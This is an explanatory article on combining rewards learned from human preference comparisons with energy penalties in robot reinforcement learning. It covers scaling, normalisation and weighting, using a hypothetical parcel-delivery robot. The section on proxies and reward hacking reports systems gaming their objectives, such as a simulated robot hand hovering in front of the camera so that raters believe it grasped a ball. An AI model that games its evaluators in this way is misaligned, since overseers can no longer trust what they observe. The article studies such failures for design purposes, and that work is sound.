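# Adding Energy-Efficiency Terms to Rewards Learned from Human Preferences

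## Learned rewards, energy terms and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or other AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts over many attempts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers can write the score as a formula or fit it to people's judgements, usually by showing people two short recordings of behaviour and asking which is better. Designers often combine the two by subtracting a hand-written penalty for energy use from a score learned from people. The penalty's weight sets how much of the learned score each joule cancels, and neither the comparisons nor the robot's physics determines what that weight should be.

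Suppose a four-legged robot carries parcels from a van to people's doors. Customers watch pairs of clips of the robot climbing steps or crossing a driveway, and pick the clip they like better. The robot's maker wants more deliveries from each battery charge. This example is hypothetical but close to reality. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) lists carrying parcels up the stairs of an apartment block among the jobs that people increasingly ask legged robots to do.

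### Policy, reward and return

The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. For a walking robot this is usually a neural network that takes in joint angles, the tilt of the body and the commanded speed, dozens of times a second, and puts out a target position for each joint. After every such step the robot receives a reward, a single number. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones shrunk:

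return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually set slightly below 1, determines how far ahead a consequence can still matter. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used γ = 0.995 for simulated robots, so a reward 200 steps ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead for less than 1%. Their simulations ran at roughly 10 to 40 steps a second, so a reward two minutes away adds almost nothing to the return. This matters for energy because a robot's motor draws current now, while the parcel it carries arrives, or its battery runs flat, much later. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists discounting, the accumulation of rewards over time and competition between reward components as reasons why designers struggle to predict how a new term will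 change behaviour.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Customers would have trouble writing a formula for an acceptable approach to their front door, but they can compare two approaches easily enough. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reviewed a body of work that replaces the numerical reward with such comparisons. One attraction, on their account, was that nobody has to fix the trade-off between several objectives beforehand. (An energy term with a fixed weight brings exactly that trade-off back.)

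Learning a reward from human preferences with deep neural networks goes back to Christiano and colleagues. Their method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the robot acts under its current policy, which is a neural network, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from recordings of the robot and sends them to a person, who answers whether the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or they can't tell. In the third, another algorithm refits a second neural network, the learned reward R, to all the answers so far, and the policy then trains on the updated R.

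Fitting R requires some link between a numerical score and a person's choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the learned reward summed over all the steps of clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B). If the two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap in points predicting how often one player beats another. Developers of language models use the same preference model to learn rewards from pairs of answers, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

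For each comparison, the fitting step takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the current R gave to the clip the person chose, then adds these values up. Suppose R scores clip A 3 points higher than clip B. A person who picks A adds 0.05 to the total, and a person who picks B adds 3.05. The algorithm adjusts R to make the total small, so an unexpected answer affects R much more than an expected one. A tie counts half for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are left out. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, since raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the comparisons don't determine R's zero point, and its scale is partly a matter of convention. This makes it awkward to subtract an energy term measured in joules from R.

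The method requires little human effort. With 700 comparisons, it performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The standard versions of those robot tasks subtract points for large torques, torque being the twisting force of a motor. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties, according to the same paper's appendix, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque, so the penalties poorly represent what the person prefers. Likewise, the delivery robot's customers can hardly tell from a two-second clip whether the knee motors drew 100 watts or 200, so R can reflect energy use only as far as it shows in the movement. The maker therefore wants to train on a combined reward, in the simplest case R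 − λE, where E is the energy used and λ is the energy weight.

### Measuring energy

Designers can choose from several formulas for E. The simplest is squared torque, summed over the joints. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* that torque is roughly proportional to the current in the motor, and that current heats the windings in proportion to its square, so squared torque is roughly proportional to this heating. Another option is mechanical power, which is torque times joint velocity and measures the rate at which the motor does work on the leg. A third is cost of transport, P/(mgv), which divides power by weight and speed to give a dimensionless measure of the energy used per metre travelled per unit of weight.

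These measures can disagree widely. When the delivery robot stands at a door with bent knees and a heavy parcel on its back, its joints do not move, so its mechanical power is zero, but its motors still drain the battery as heat to hold torque. *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots* (2025) therefore adds positive mechanical power to a heating term based on squared torque. A designer who logs only torque can also conclude that a robot is working harder when its mechanical power has fallen. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with hand-written penalties and scores from an AI model that judges video, without human raters. In their main result, which comes from a single run, the robot's joints moved more slowly, so its mechanical power was 43% lower than under an earlier method even though its torque was 6% higher.

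Papers differ even in how they calculate "mechanical power." When a robot goes down stairs, its motors mostly brake, and torque times velocity turns negative. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, keep the sign, so braking lowers the calculated energy use. The *Kinodynamic* formula sets the mechanical part to zero when it is negative, on the assumption that the battery cannot recharge. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) takes absolute values, so braking counts as much as pushing. The right choice depends on the robot's electronics. For the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, Ségas and colleagues model braking energy as flowing back into the electrical supply. Fu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's real consumption is not directly measurable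 and that their formula is an estimate.

Cost of transport accounts for speed, so it can rank behaviors differently from power. If a 40 kg robot draws 400 W at 1 m/s and 300 W at 0.5 m/s, slowing down reduces power but raises cost of transport from about 1.0 to 1.5. Speed also changed the ranking of the skating humanoid's two ways of moving. Walking was more efficient below 0.5 m/s, and skating was at least as efficient at almost every speed above that. A parked robot draws the least power, but its cost of transport is undefined because the formula divides by speed, which is zero.

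### Why designers penalise energy

Heat often limits legged robots more than battery life does, though battery life is the more obvious reason to penalize energy use. Ségas and colleagues had a Go2 carry 5 kg at 1 m/s. Under a conventionally trained policy, one of its motors overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km, with most of the battery unused. Under a policy trained with a penalty on predicted motor temperature, the robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty. Qian and colleagues saw the same pattern on an older robot, the Unitree A1, carrying 3 kg. A front knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes without a temperature term in the reward, while with one the robot operated for more than 27 minutes.

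The other common reasons for adding an energy term are to reduce wear and make motion smoother. Fast joint motion wears out actuators and raises energy use, and policies trained without a smoothness objective tend to be jerky, according to *PhySA*. An energy term can also greatly reduce the need for other reward terms. The reward in *LoComposition* (2026) is a score for following the commanded speed minus a penalty on mechanical power, with no terms for how long a foot stays in the air or how high it lifts.

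Apart from *PhySA*, which used AI-generated scores, all these robots trained on hand-written task rewards, so their relevance to the delivery robot has to be inferred. A motor heats up in the same way whatever reward led to the torque, so the reasons for wanting an energy term carry over to a reward learned from people, but the weights that worked in these studies do not, because they were set relative to rewards on a different scale.

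### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of the real goal, normally because the goal is hard to measure or optimise. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of video platforms that optimised watch-time in place of users' well-being. The delivery robot's combined reward contains at least two proxies. R, which is learned from hundreds of very short clips, stands in for what customers want, and E, which is calculated with one of the formulas above, stands in for battery life.

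Reward hacking means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, but it leaves open how bad the outcome has to be before it counts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses an existing policy as the baseline. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the baseline. For the delivery robot, the baseline could be last year's controller. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and the true reward may still diverge without limit on behaviour the baseline never shows, and that hard optimisation tends to lead to such behaviour.

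Rewards learned from people can also be hacked. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the 2017 experiments, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluators. Engineered terms can be exploited too. The temperature model of Ségas and colleagues includes cooling from moving air, and they fed it the commanded speed instead of the measured speed, explicitly to prevent reward hacking. Otherwise, the robot could presumably have lowered its predicted temperature by walking faster than commanded.

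When a reward includes an energy term, it can be hard to tell whether reward hacking has occurred. If the delivery robot starts to shuffle up the path at half its old speed, customers may well be annoyed, but the maker did want to save energy. Whether this is hacking depends on how much slowness a longer battery life is worth, and the true objective has to specify that trade-off before anyone can call the slower pace a failure.

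### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, narrow scope

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, all with hand-written rewards, and sorted them by the kind of mistake. The true reward fell in five of the nine: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong quantity, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are far too few to rank the kinds of mistake. One of the proxies that seemed harmless, which penalized jerky movement too little in the Atari game, became harmful with longer training.

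What they call misweighting means that the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. Their traffic example already concerns energy, because the true objective combines commuting time with acceleration, which is included because of carbon emissions. The proxy penalises acceleration too little. If λ is too small, the delivery robot moves briskly but its battery runs out before the last stop, and if λ is too large, the robot moves too slowly on stairs or never learns to climb them. Ségas and colleagues found an upper limit when they added a squared-torque penalty to their conventional reward. The largest weight at which policies still learned to walk on all the training terrains was 0.0003.

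A proxy can also measure the wrong quantity, which the paper calls an "ontological" error. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed instead of commuting time. Larger networks learned to stop a car permanently on the on-ramp, so traffic on the main road moved faster but the passengers in the stopped car never finished their commute. Overheating is an example of the same error with energy. A Go2 robot shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C, but an energy penalty sums over all the joints, so a gait can use little energy overall and still overload one knee. The conventional reward in the Go2 experiment already penalized joint power and uneven power across the joints, and the robot trained on it stopped after 19 minutes.

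A proxy's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. For example, a city might monitor traffic only on its highways and push the congestion into side streets. Training episodes for walking robots last seconds, while motors heat up over tens of minutes. According to Ségas and colleagues' figures, a 10 W change in a motor's heating changes its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and about twenty degrees in the long run. A penalty on the temperature within an episode therefore barely separates a good gait from one that would overheat the motors, which is why they penalised the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle.

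An energy term can also cover too few of the robot's components. Energy terms usually count only the motors, but the battery also powers the computer and the electronics. Suppose these draw a steady 40 W. Over a one-kilometre round, they use 40 kJ at 1 m/s and 80 kJ at 0.5 m/s, so a delivery robot that slows down to save motor power can finish with less charge than it would have at the higher speed.

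## Ways of combining a learned reward with engineered terms

Subtracting λE from R is one way to combine a learned reward with an energy term. Designers can also fit the learned part around an engineered reward, so that people's comparisons can overrule it, or multiply the two parts. None of the systems in this section was designed to save energy. Their results show how the combinations behave, but the conclusions about energy terms are inferred mostly from the formulas.

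### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, the designer fits R to comparisons, writes the engineered terms g₁, g₂ and so on as formulas, and trains the robot on

combined reward = R + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

For the energy term, g = −E and w = λ. In a sum, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. Suppose the delivery robot can approach a door smoothly, scoring R = 5 and using 300 J, or in a crouching shuffle, scoring 3.5 and using 100 J. Under the Bradley-Terry model, customers would pick the smooth approach 82% of the time. But at λ = 0.01 per joule, the smooth approach has a total reward of 5 − 3 = 2 and the shuffle 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so training favours the shuffle. The penalty per joule is also the same on a customer's doorstep as on an empty pavement.

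In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2 and simulated robotic hands with the weighted sum βR + r_task, where R is the learned reward and r_task is a hand-written task reward. The preferences came from a language model, GPT-4o mini, instead of people. It compared pairs of short trajectories using their numerical logs and written criteria, such as keeping to the commanded speed. The weight β was 1 in every task except a backflip, where it was 50 to offset the large scales of some terms in the hand-written reward. The higher weight therefore had little to do with how much the preferences mattered.

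Adding the learned part to the same hand-written reward raised success from 92% to 99% on a task with a kettle and a cup, and from 91% to 97% at passing a ball from one hand to the other. On the backflip, the hand-written reward alone produced an average maximum rotation of 49°, while the sum of the two produced the full 360°. The learned part also changed how the robot walked. At 1.5 m/s, it took 4.54 steps a second with instructions for quick steps and 1.67 with instructions for slow ones, compared with 2.78 under the hand-written reward alone. Differences this large probably affect energy use, since swinging a leg takes power.

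Learning every term from comparisons doesn't get rid of the weights. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, asked a language model to compare simulated runs of a Go2 separately for speed tracking, stability and smoothness, and trained a score for each. The resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward. But the designers still chose the weights by hand: 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat and hilly ground. On stairs and among obstacles they raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 to prevent stumbling. If the right price of smoothness changes by a factor of 2.5 with the terrain, an energy weight chosen on flat ground could easily be wrong on stairs. (Designers can also fit such weights to people's answers, though Chen and colleagues did not.)

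MAPL also rewards the robot for the change in its score from one step to the next instead of the score itself, which would change how much an added energy penalty counts. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, however long the episode lasts, while energy use keeps accumulating. With a discount factor γ, rewarding changes multiplies the learned part of the return by 1 − γ, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. At γ = 0.99, the learned part shrinks a hundredfold, so an energy penalty with the same λ would count a hundred times as much relative to it.

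### Putting the weight on people's side

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did learn from people. Their annotators answered 350 queries about pairs of paths that a simulated off-road robot took to a goal, and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The hand-written task reward gave a bonus for reaching the goal, penalised collisions, and included control-related penalties to make the path smooth. The robot trained on

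combined reward = r_task + λ_H R

after the researchers had normalised both parts. The weight λ_H multiplies the learned reward, whereas λ multiplies the energy term. Dividing everything by λ_H doesn't change which policy is best, and gives R + r_task/λ_H. So at λ_H = 0.1, one unit of the task reward is worth ten units of the learned reward. Raising λ_H to 0.2 halves the price of control effort in units of R, but it also halves the price of a collision.

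At λ_H = 0.2 the combined reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. Whether people preferred the policy with more weight on R depended on how the researchers had trained R. Three raters judged pairs of paths without knowing which policy had produced them. When R was trained on the comparisons alone, doubling λ_H from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the share of judgements in the policy's favour from 33% to 23%. When training also used the reason tags and a penalty on large or jumpy learned rewards, the same doubling raised the share from 67% to 80%, while success fell from 78% to 73%. Three raters are too few to rely much on any single figure, and the drop in success is within the noise. Still, a designer who worries that the energy term is outweighing people's preferences can't assume that a larger weight on R will fix it, because the larger weight also amplifies the errors in a poorly fitted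 R.

### Fitting the comparisons to the total

In a weighted sum, the comparisons determine R without regard to the engineered terms. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, instead fit the comparisons to the total. They start from an engineered reward r₀, which they call the prior reward, and add a learned residual r′:

combined reward = r₀ + r′

The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but a clip's score is now the sum of r₀ + r′ over its steps. Training keeps r₀ fixed and adjusts r′ until the total predicts the choices. The residual network also receives the value of r₀ as an input, so it can easily reinforce the prior in some situations and cancel it in others.

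For a robot arm, the hand-written r₀ was typically the negative distance from the gripper to the object plus the distance from the object to its target. Cao and colleagues also tried priors written by GPT-5 and priors inferred from demonstrations. In most experiments the labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. The method was much less sensitive to wrong labels than learning from comparisons alone. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the arm pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts with a hand-written prior and in 16.0% without one. When 15% were wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 2.3%.

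In one experiment, five human volunteers answered 400 queries about a window-opening task, and the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, an earlier preference-learning method. The interface showed each clip's cumulative reward above the animation as a reference for close calls, so the volunteers' answers were not based on the animation alone.

Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it pushed the arm away from the task. The arm still reached 100% success on the button task because the learned residual cancelled the reversed reward. It also recovered on a door-unlocking task, but learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no hand-written reward.

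This ability to cancel the prior is useful when r₀ is a rough guess at what people want, but it undermines an energy penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's maker sets r₀ = −λE and fits the residual r′ to customers' choices. Customers can't see energy use, so it doesn't affect their choice between two clips that look equally good. The penalty therefore makes the total reward predict their choices less well, and fitting pushes r′ to offset it. With enough comparisons, the total approaches a reward for what customers can see and like, and most of the incentive to save energy disappears. Cao and colleagues did not test an energy prior, but their reversed-prior result suggests that the residual would cancel it. Adding the penalty after the fitting, as in a weighted sum, preserves it.

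The penalty could also survive because there are few comparisons, or because it is too large for the residual network to cancel. The network's output is limited to between −1 and 1 at each step. Cao and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid tuning weights, but this limit has much the same effect as a weight. They say in their appendix that the residual could not correct a prior with a far larger spread and would overwhelm one with a far smaller spread, so they rescale the prior. The formula in the main text divides the prior by its own standard deviation, which would remove λ, since doubling λ also doubles the standard deviation. The appendix gives a milder formula that divides only when the standard deviation is above 1.

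*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also calls its learned part a residual but, according to its equations, fits that part to the labels by itself and adds the engineered part afterwards. For the engineered part, a language model writes several candidate reward formulas, and the system keeps the one that agrees most often with a set of preference labels. A neural network learns the residual from the same kind of labels, which a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) produces by comparing videos. *CoRe* clips each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the two with equal weight.

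Across seven simulated manipulation tasks, this combination succeeded 99% of the time. The paper reports averages of 83% for the formula alone and 59% for the learned network alone. On a hammering task, a reward for task completion alone sometimes led the robot to strike the nail with the hammer's handle, the kind of mistake that preference labels are meant to catch. The clipping would cause trouble for an energy term, though, because once a large penalty has pushed the formula's output down to −0.5, using more energy adds no further penalty.

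### The engineered reward as a prior belief

Cao and colleagues justify their residual with a Bayesian argument. Before seeing any comparisons, they assume that the true reward is probably close to the engineered one, with deviations that follow a bell curve. They then use the comparisons to update this belief. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) had already tried a similar construction in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, and explained why it doesn't settle the conflict between two rewards, even though it seems like a principled way to avoid choosing a weight.

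Their learned reward came from neither comparisons nor ratings. In one of their small simulated worlds, a person named Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that Alice cares about it. The researchers first combined this inferred reward with the instruction by addition:

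final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The two parts tend to conflict. The inferred reward usually favours leaving the room as it is, because Alice has already arranged it to suit her, while the instruction requires a change. Shah and colleagues had to tune λ to balance them.

In the Bayesian version, they centred the prior's bell curve on the specified reward, updated it on the state of the room, and used the result as the final reward. This version has no λ, but the same conflict arises in choosing the prior. Centring the curve on the specified reward assumes that Alice's own reward is probably similar to it. Shah and colleagues point out that this assumption is predictably wrong, since Alice gives the robot an instruction precisely to change a room that already suits her. Yet if the prior puts little weight on the specified reward, the final reward no longer motivates the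 robot to carry out the instruction. The width of the curve replaces λ in setting this trade-off. The wider the curve, the more the final reward depends on the evidence from the room rather than on the specified reward.

The researchers compared the two methods in three of their worlds over a range of trade-offs. Both earned similar shares of the true reward, with slight evidence that addition was more robust. These were toy problems with known physics and hand-coded features, so the similar results are weak evidence about real robots. The argument about the prior doesn't depend on the experiment, though, and it applies at least as well to energy. Customers' preferences are predictably different from "use as few joules as possible", so a prior centred on an energy penalty starts from a false belief, and somebody still has to choose how strong to make the prior. Shah and colleagues suggest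 that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask for more information.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A designer can also multiply the task score by a factor that shrinks as energy use grows, for example

combined reward = R × exp(−cE)

where c sets how fast the factor falls. None of the preference-learning systems in this section does this with a learned reward. The formula gives each joule a price in percent. At c = 0.02 per joule, an extra joule costs about 2% of whatever the robot is earning, so saving energy is worth a lot when the task is going well and almost nothing when it is going badly.

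Suppose the delivery robot can either stand by the van, which scores 0.05 and uses no energy, or climb a step, which scores 1 and uses 50 J. With a sum and λ = 0.02, standing earns 0.05 and climbing earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot learns to stand still. This is an inactivity solution, a policy that earns an acceptable combined reward by doing little or nothing. With the product and c = 0.02, standing still earns 0.05 but climbing earns 0.37. When the task score is near zero, the product is too, however little energy the robot uses.

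Some hand-written rewards multiply their terms. Cao and colleagues' appendix describes a standard simulated task in which a two-legged walker earns a posture score multiplied by a factor that grows with speed. They also asked GPT-5 to write a reward for the task, and it added a speed term weighted 1.0 to uprightness and height terms weighted 0.5 each. A walker that stands still at the right height earns half the maximum under GPT-5's sum and one sixth under the original product. Used as a prior, GPT-5's reward led to slower learning than a simple penalty for leaning over, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the reward for standing still.

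However, multiplying the terms rules out inactivity only if the task score for doing nothing is close to zero. The same benchmark has a four-legged task whose reward multiplies an uprightness factor by a speed factor. According to the formula in the appendix, the speed factor is still 0.5 at a standstill, so an upright robot that never moves earns half the maximum reward, just as it does under GPT-5's sum.

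That is a problem for learned rewards, because comparisons don't determine R's zero point. Suppose the fitted R gives some stretch of walking a score of −2. Multiplying by exp(−1) changes this to −0.74, which is higher, so the robot gains by using more energy. The designer has to convert R to a positive number first. The obvious conversion is exp(R), since the Bradley-Terry model makes the odds of choosing clip A over clip B equal to exp(R(A)) divided by exp(R(B)). But exp(R) × exp(−cE) equals exp(R − cE), which ranks whole clips exactly as the sum R − cE does. To get the protection of a product, the designer has to decide which behaviour counts as worthless, such as standing by the van, and shift R so that this behaviour scores zero. (Limiting energy with a constraint, such as an average power budget, avoids this step but requires choosing the limit.)

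### Effort terms in published systems

Penalties on torque and abrupt movement are routine in hand-written rewards for walking robots. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives a weight of 7.0 to following the commanded speed, −0.6 to changes in the action and −0.0005 to joint torque. The reward in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) is a weighted sum that also discourages excessive torque and abrupt changes of action. The expert reward that Chen and colleagues used for comparison has a weight of −0.00001 on squared torque, which is not comparable to the −0.0005 above because that weight multiplies torque itself.

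Such terms look much rarer alongside rewards learned from people. Christiano and colleagues removed theirs. MAPL learns a smoothness score from a language model's judgements and has no torque or energy term. Cao and colleagues' hand-written priors concern distances and posture. Jian and colleagues took their hand-written rewards from existing expert designs, which probably do penalise torque on the walking tasks, but their preferences came from a language model. The scores in *PhySA* also came from an AI model. Only Nayak and colleagues clearly combined a reward learned from people with a hand-written penalty on control, and they used that penalty for smoothness, not energy. These systems are too few to give a reliable percentage, and they provide very little direct evidence about the delivery robot's combined reward.

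In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone policy using a reward learned entirely from human preferences, with no engineered terms. One annotator compared pairs of simulated flights, giving 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took under five hours. The resulting policy flew continuous vertical loops on a real 220-gram drone.

For comparison, the researchers also wrote a reward by hand that favoured circular motion and penalised leaving the plane of the circle and sending the motors high-frequency commands. Excluding ties, it agreed with the annotator on 60.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limits of hand-written rewards. That may be right, but some of it could also come from inconsistency in the single annotator's answers. They acknowledge that annotators can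 judge the shape and smoothness of a flight but can't directly perceive thrust commands or energy consumption, so the learned policy may look good and still be inefficient.

In other runs, Merk and colleagues replaced the annotator with a program that always chose the flight with the higher hand-written reward. That reward's penalty on high-frequency commands influenced the labels and, through them, the learned reward, without appearing as a separate term. An energy term could be included the same way, with its weight set in the program. For human annotators, Merk and colleagues suggest adding control measurements to the video, which would let people weigh effort themselves.

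## Why the weight on energy has no fixed meaning

In the combined reward R − λE, the energy weight λ converts joules into units of R. A joule is a fixed unit, but the size of a unit of R depends on who answered the comparisons, how carefully they answered, and how the software fitted and rescaled the results. The same λ = 0.05 can therefore penalize energy use heavily with one learned reward and barely with another, even if both rewards were learned from people who want the same things from the robot.

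### What a unit of R measures

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every clip's score does not change its predictions. R's zero point is therefore arbitrary.

The scale is harder to see. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from a simple picture of raters. Each option has a true value V. Each rater adds a personal bias to both values and picks the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then

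P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / s))

where s measures how widely the biases vary. The choices depend only on V divided by s, so that ratio is what the fitting step recovers as R. R doubles if people care twice as much about the difference between two clips, and it also doubles if they care exactly as much as before but answer half as noisily. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point algebraically: multiplying the reward weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a sense of the size of the effect. Doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in reward, and a pair that raters judged correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%.

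Suppose the delivery robot can climb a doorstep with motion A or motion B, and customers prefer A 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gap of 2 units of R. Motion A uses 60 J more, so at λ = 0.05 per joule its extra penalty is 3. B then scores 1 unit higher, and the robot learns B. If a second group of customers preferred A 98% of the time, the gap would be 4 and A would score 1 unit higher. The second group may want A more, but they may also have watched on a larger screen or taken longer over each answer. The value of λ at which A and B tie is 0.033 per joule for the first group and 0.067 for the second, and the data don't show how much of that difference comes from stronger preferences and how much from more careful judgments.

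Assumptions in the fitting step also affect the scale. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers one time in ten, so in their model a person picks the better clip at most 95% of the time. Under that assumption, 88% agreement implies a gap of about 2.5 instead of 2, and no gap is large enough to explain 98%. With the plain formula, if raters never contradict a ranking, as is often the case with scripted teachers, the fit can always improve a little by stretching R further. The scale then depends on when training stops and on how strongly the software penalises large network weights.

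Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language models needs only to put answers in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is correct when the system picks the highest-scoring answer, but not when a designer subtracts an energy term from the reward. R and 2R rank all motions identically, but R − λE and 2R − λE can rank them differently, as they do for the two groups of customers.

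### Differences that people miss

A single correction to λ would be enough if all comparisons were equally noisy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the case where the noise varies. The log-odds of a choice are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the rater gives to it, plus any built-in bias towards one option. A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the two options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Bradley-Terry fitting treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

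Nearly everyone notices when the delivery robot stumbles, but few people notice when its foot lands a centimetre from the edge of a wet step. Suppose that customers would mind both equally if they saw them, but the fitted R has a gap of 3 for the stumble and 0.3 for the badly placed foot. At λ = 0.05, the combined reward favours using up to 60 J to avoid the stumble but only up to 6 J to place the foot safely. Lowering λ tenfold would correct the limit for foot placement, but the robot would then use far too much energy everywhere else.

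Uneven attention can reverse the learned ranking. In Xing's example, A is truly the best of three options, B is second and C is worst. With one choice of numbers, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, so the majority is right about every pair. But the best-fitting scores put B above A, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, since the fit already uses the exact percentages. This example is theoretical. Xing's evidence from real votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. Those votes contain cycles beyond what chance would produce, and no single score can represent them. Comparisons of short robot clips seem likely to have the same problem, but these data don't test that.

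### Rescaling R while λ stays fixed

Refitting R during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, can change its scale. Suppose motion A scores 0.5 higher than motion B in an early fit to 100 comparisons, and 2 higher in a later fit to 700. If the penalty for A's extra energy is 1.2, the robot first trains towards B and then towards A, although neither the customers' preferences nor λ has changed.

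To deal with the shifting scale, Christiano and colleagues fitted several networks, usually three, normalised each one separately and averaged the results. They also normalised the rewards used for training to zero mean and constant standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Normalising was safe in their experiments because the policy trained on R alone, and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

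It is less safe with an energy term. If σ is the standard deviation of R before normalisation, then adding energy afterwards gives

R/σ − λE

apart from a constant. Multiplying by σ turns this into R − λσE, so the real price of a joule, on R's original scale, is λσ. Suppose the software calculates σ from the robot's recent behaviour. Early in training the robot sometimes walks and sometimes collapses, so σ might be 2. Once it walks acceptably nearly all the time, σ might be 0.5, and the price of energy has dropped by three quarters. Small remaining differences in style now count for as much as the difference between walking and collapsing once did.

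A designer can avoid this drift by freezing R and σ before adding the energy term, but freezing too early can leave R incomplete. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Freezing R only after people have compared the kinds of behaviour the trained robot shows should avoid most of this problem.

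In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scale matters when the comparisons come from people. They trained a small language model to draw floor plans. Its reward combined a frozen learned score, fitted to 90,000 comparisons by architects, with engineered terms that check each plan's geometry and function. The engineered scores lie between 0 and 1, but the learned score has no limit. Without normalisation, the learned score climbed to about 29, while geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and functional compliance at 0.76. With normalisation, the two checks reached about 0.85 and 0.95. The experiment did not involve energy, and the learned reward dominated the engineered terms rather than the reverse, but which one dominates depends on which has the larger scale.

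The normalisation replaces R with tanh(R/α), which keeps every score between −1 and 1. Values of α from 1 to 4 worked about equally well, while α = 10 lowered geometric correctness to 0.77. The likely reason is that tanh flattens out sooner when α is small. At α = 1, a raw score of 3 already gives 99.5% of the maximum, so beyond that the model can gain only by improving the geometry. At α = 10, each unit of R counts for less, but raising the learned score continues to increase the reward well past that point.

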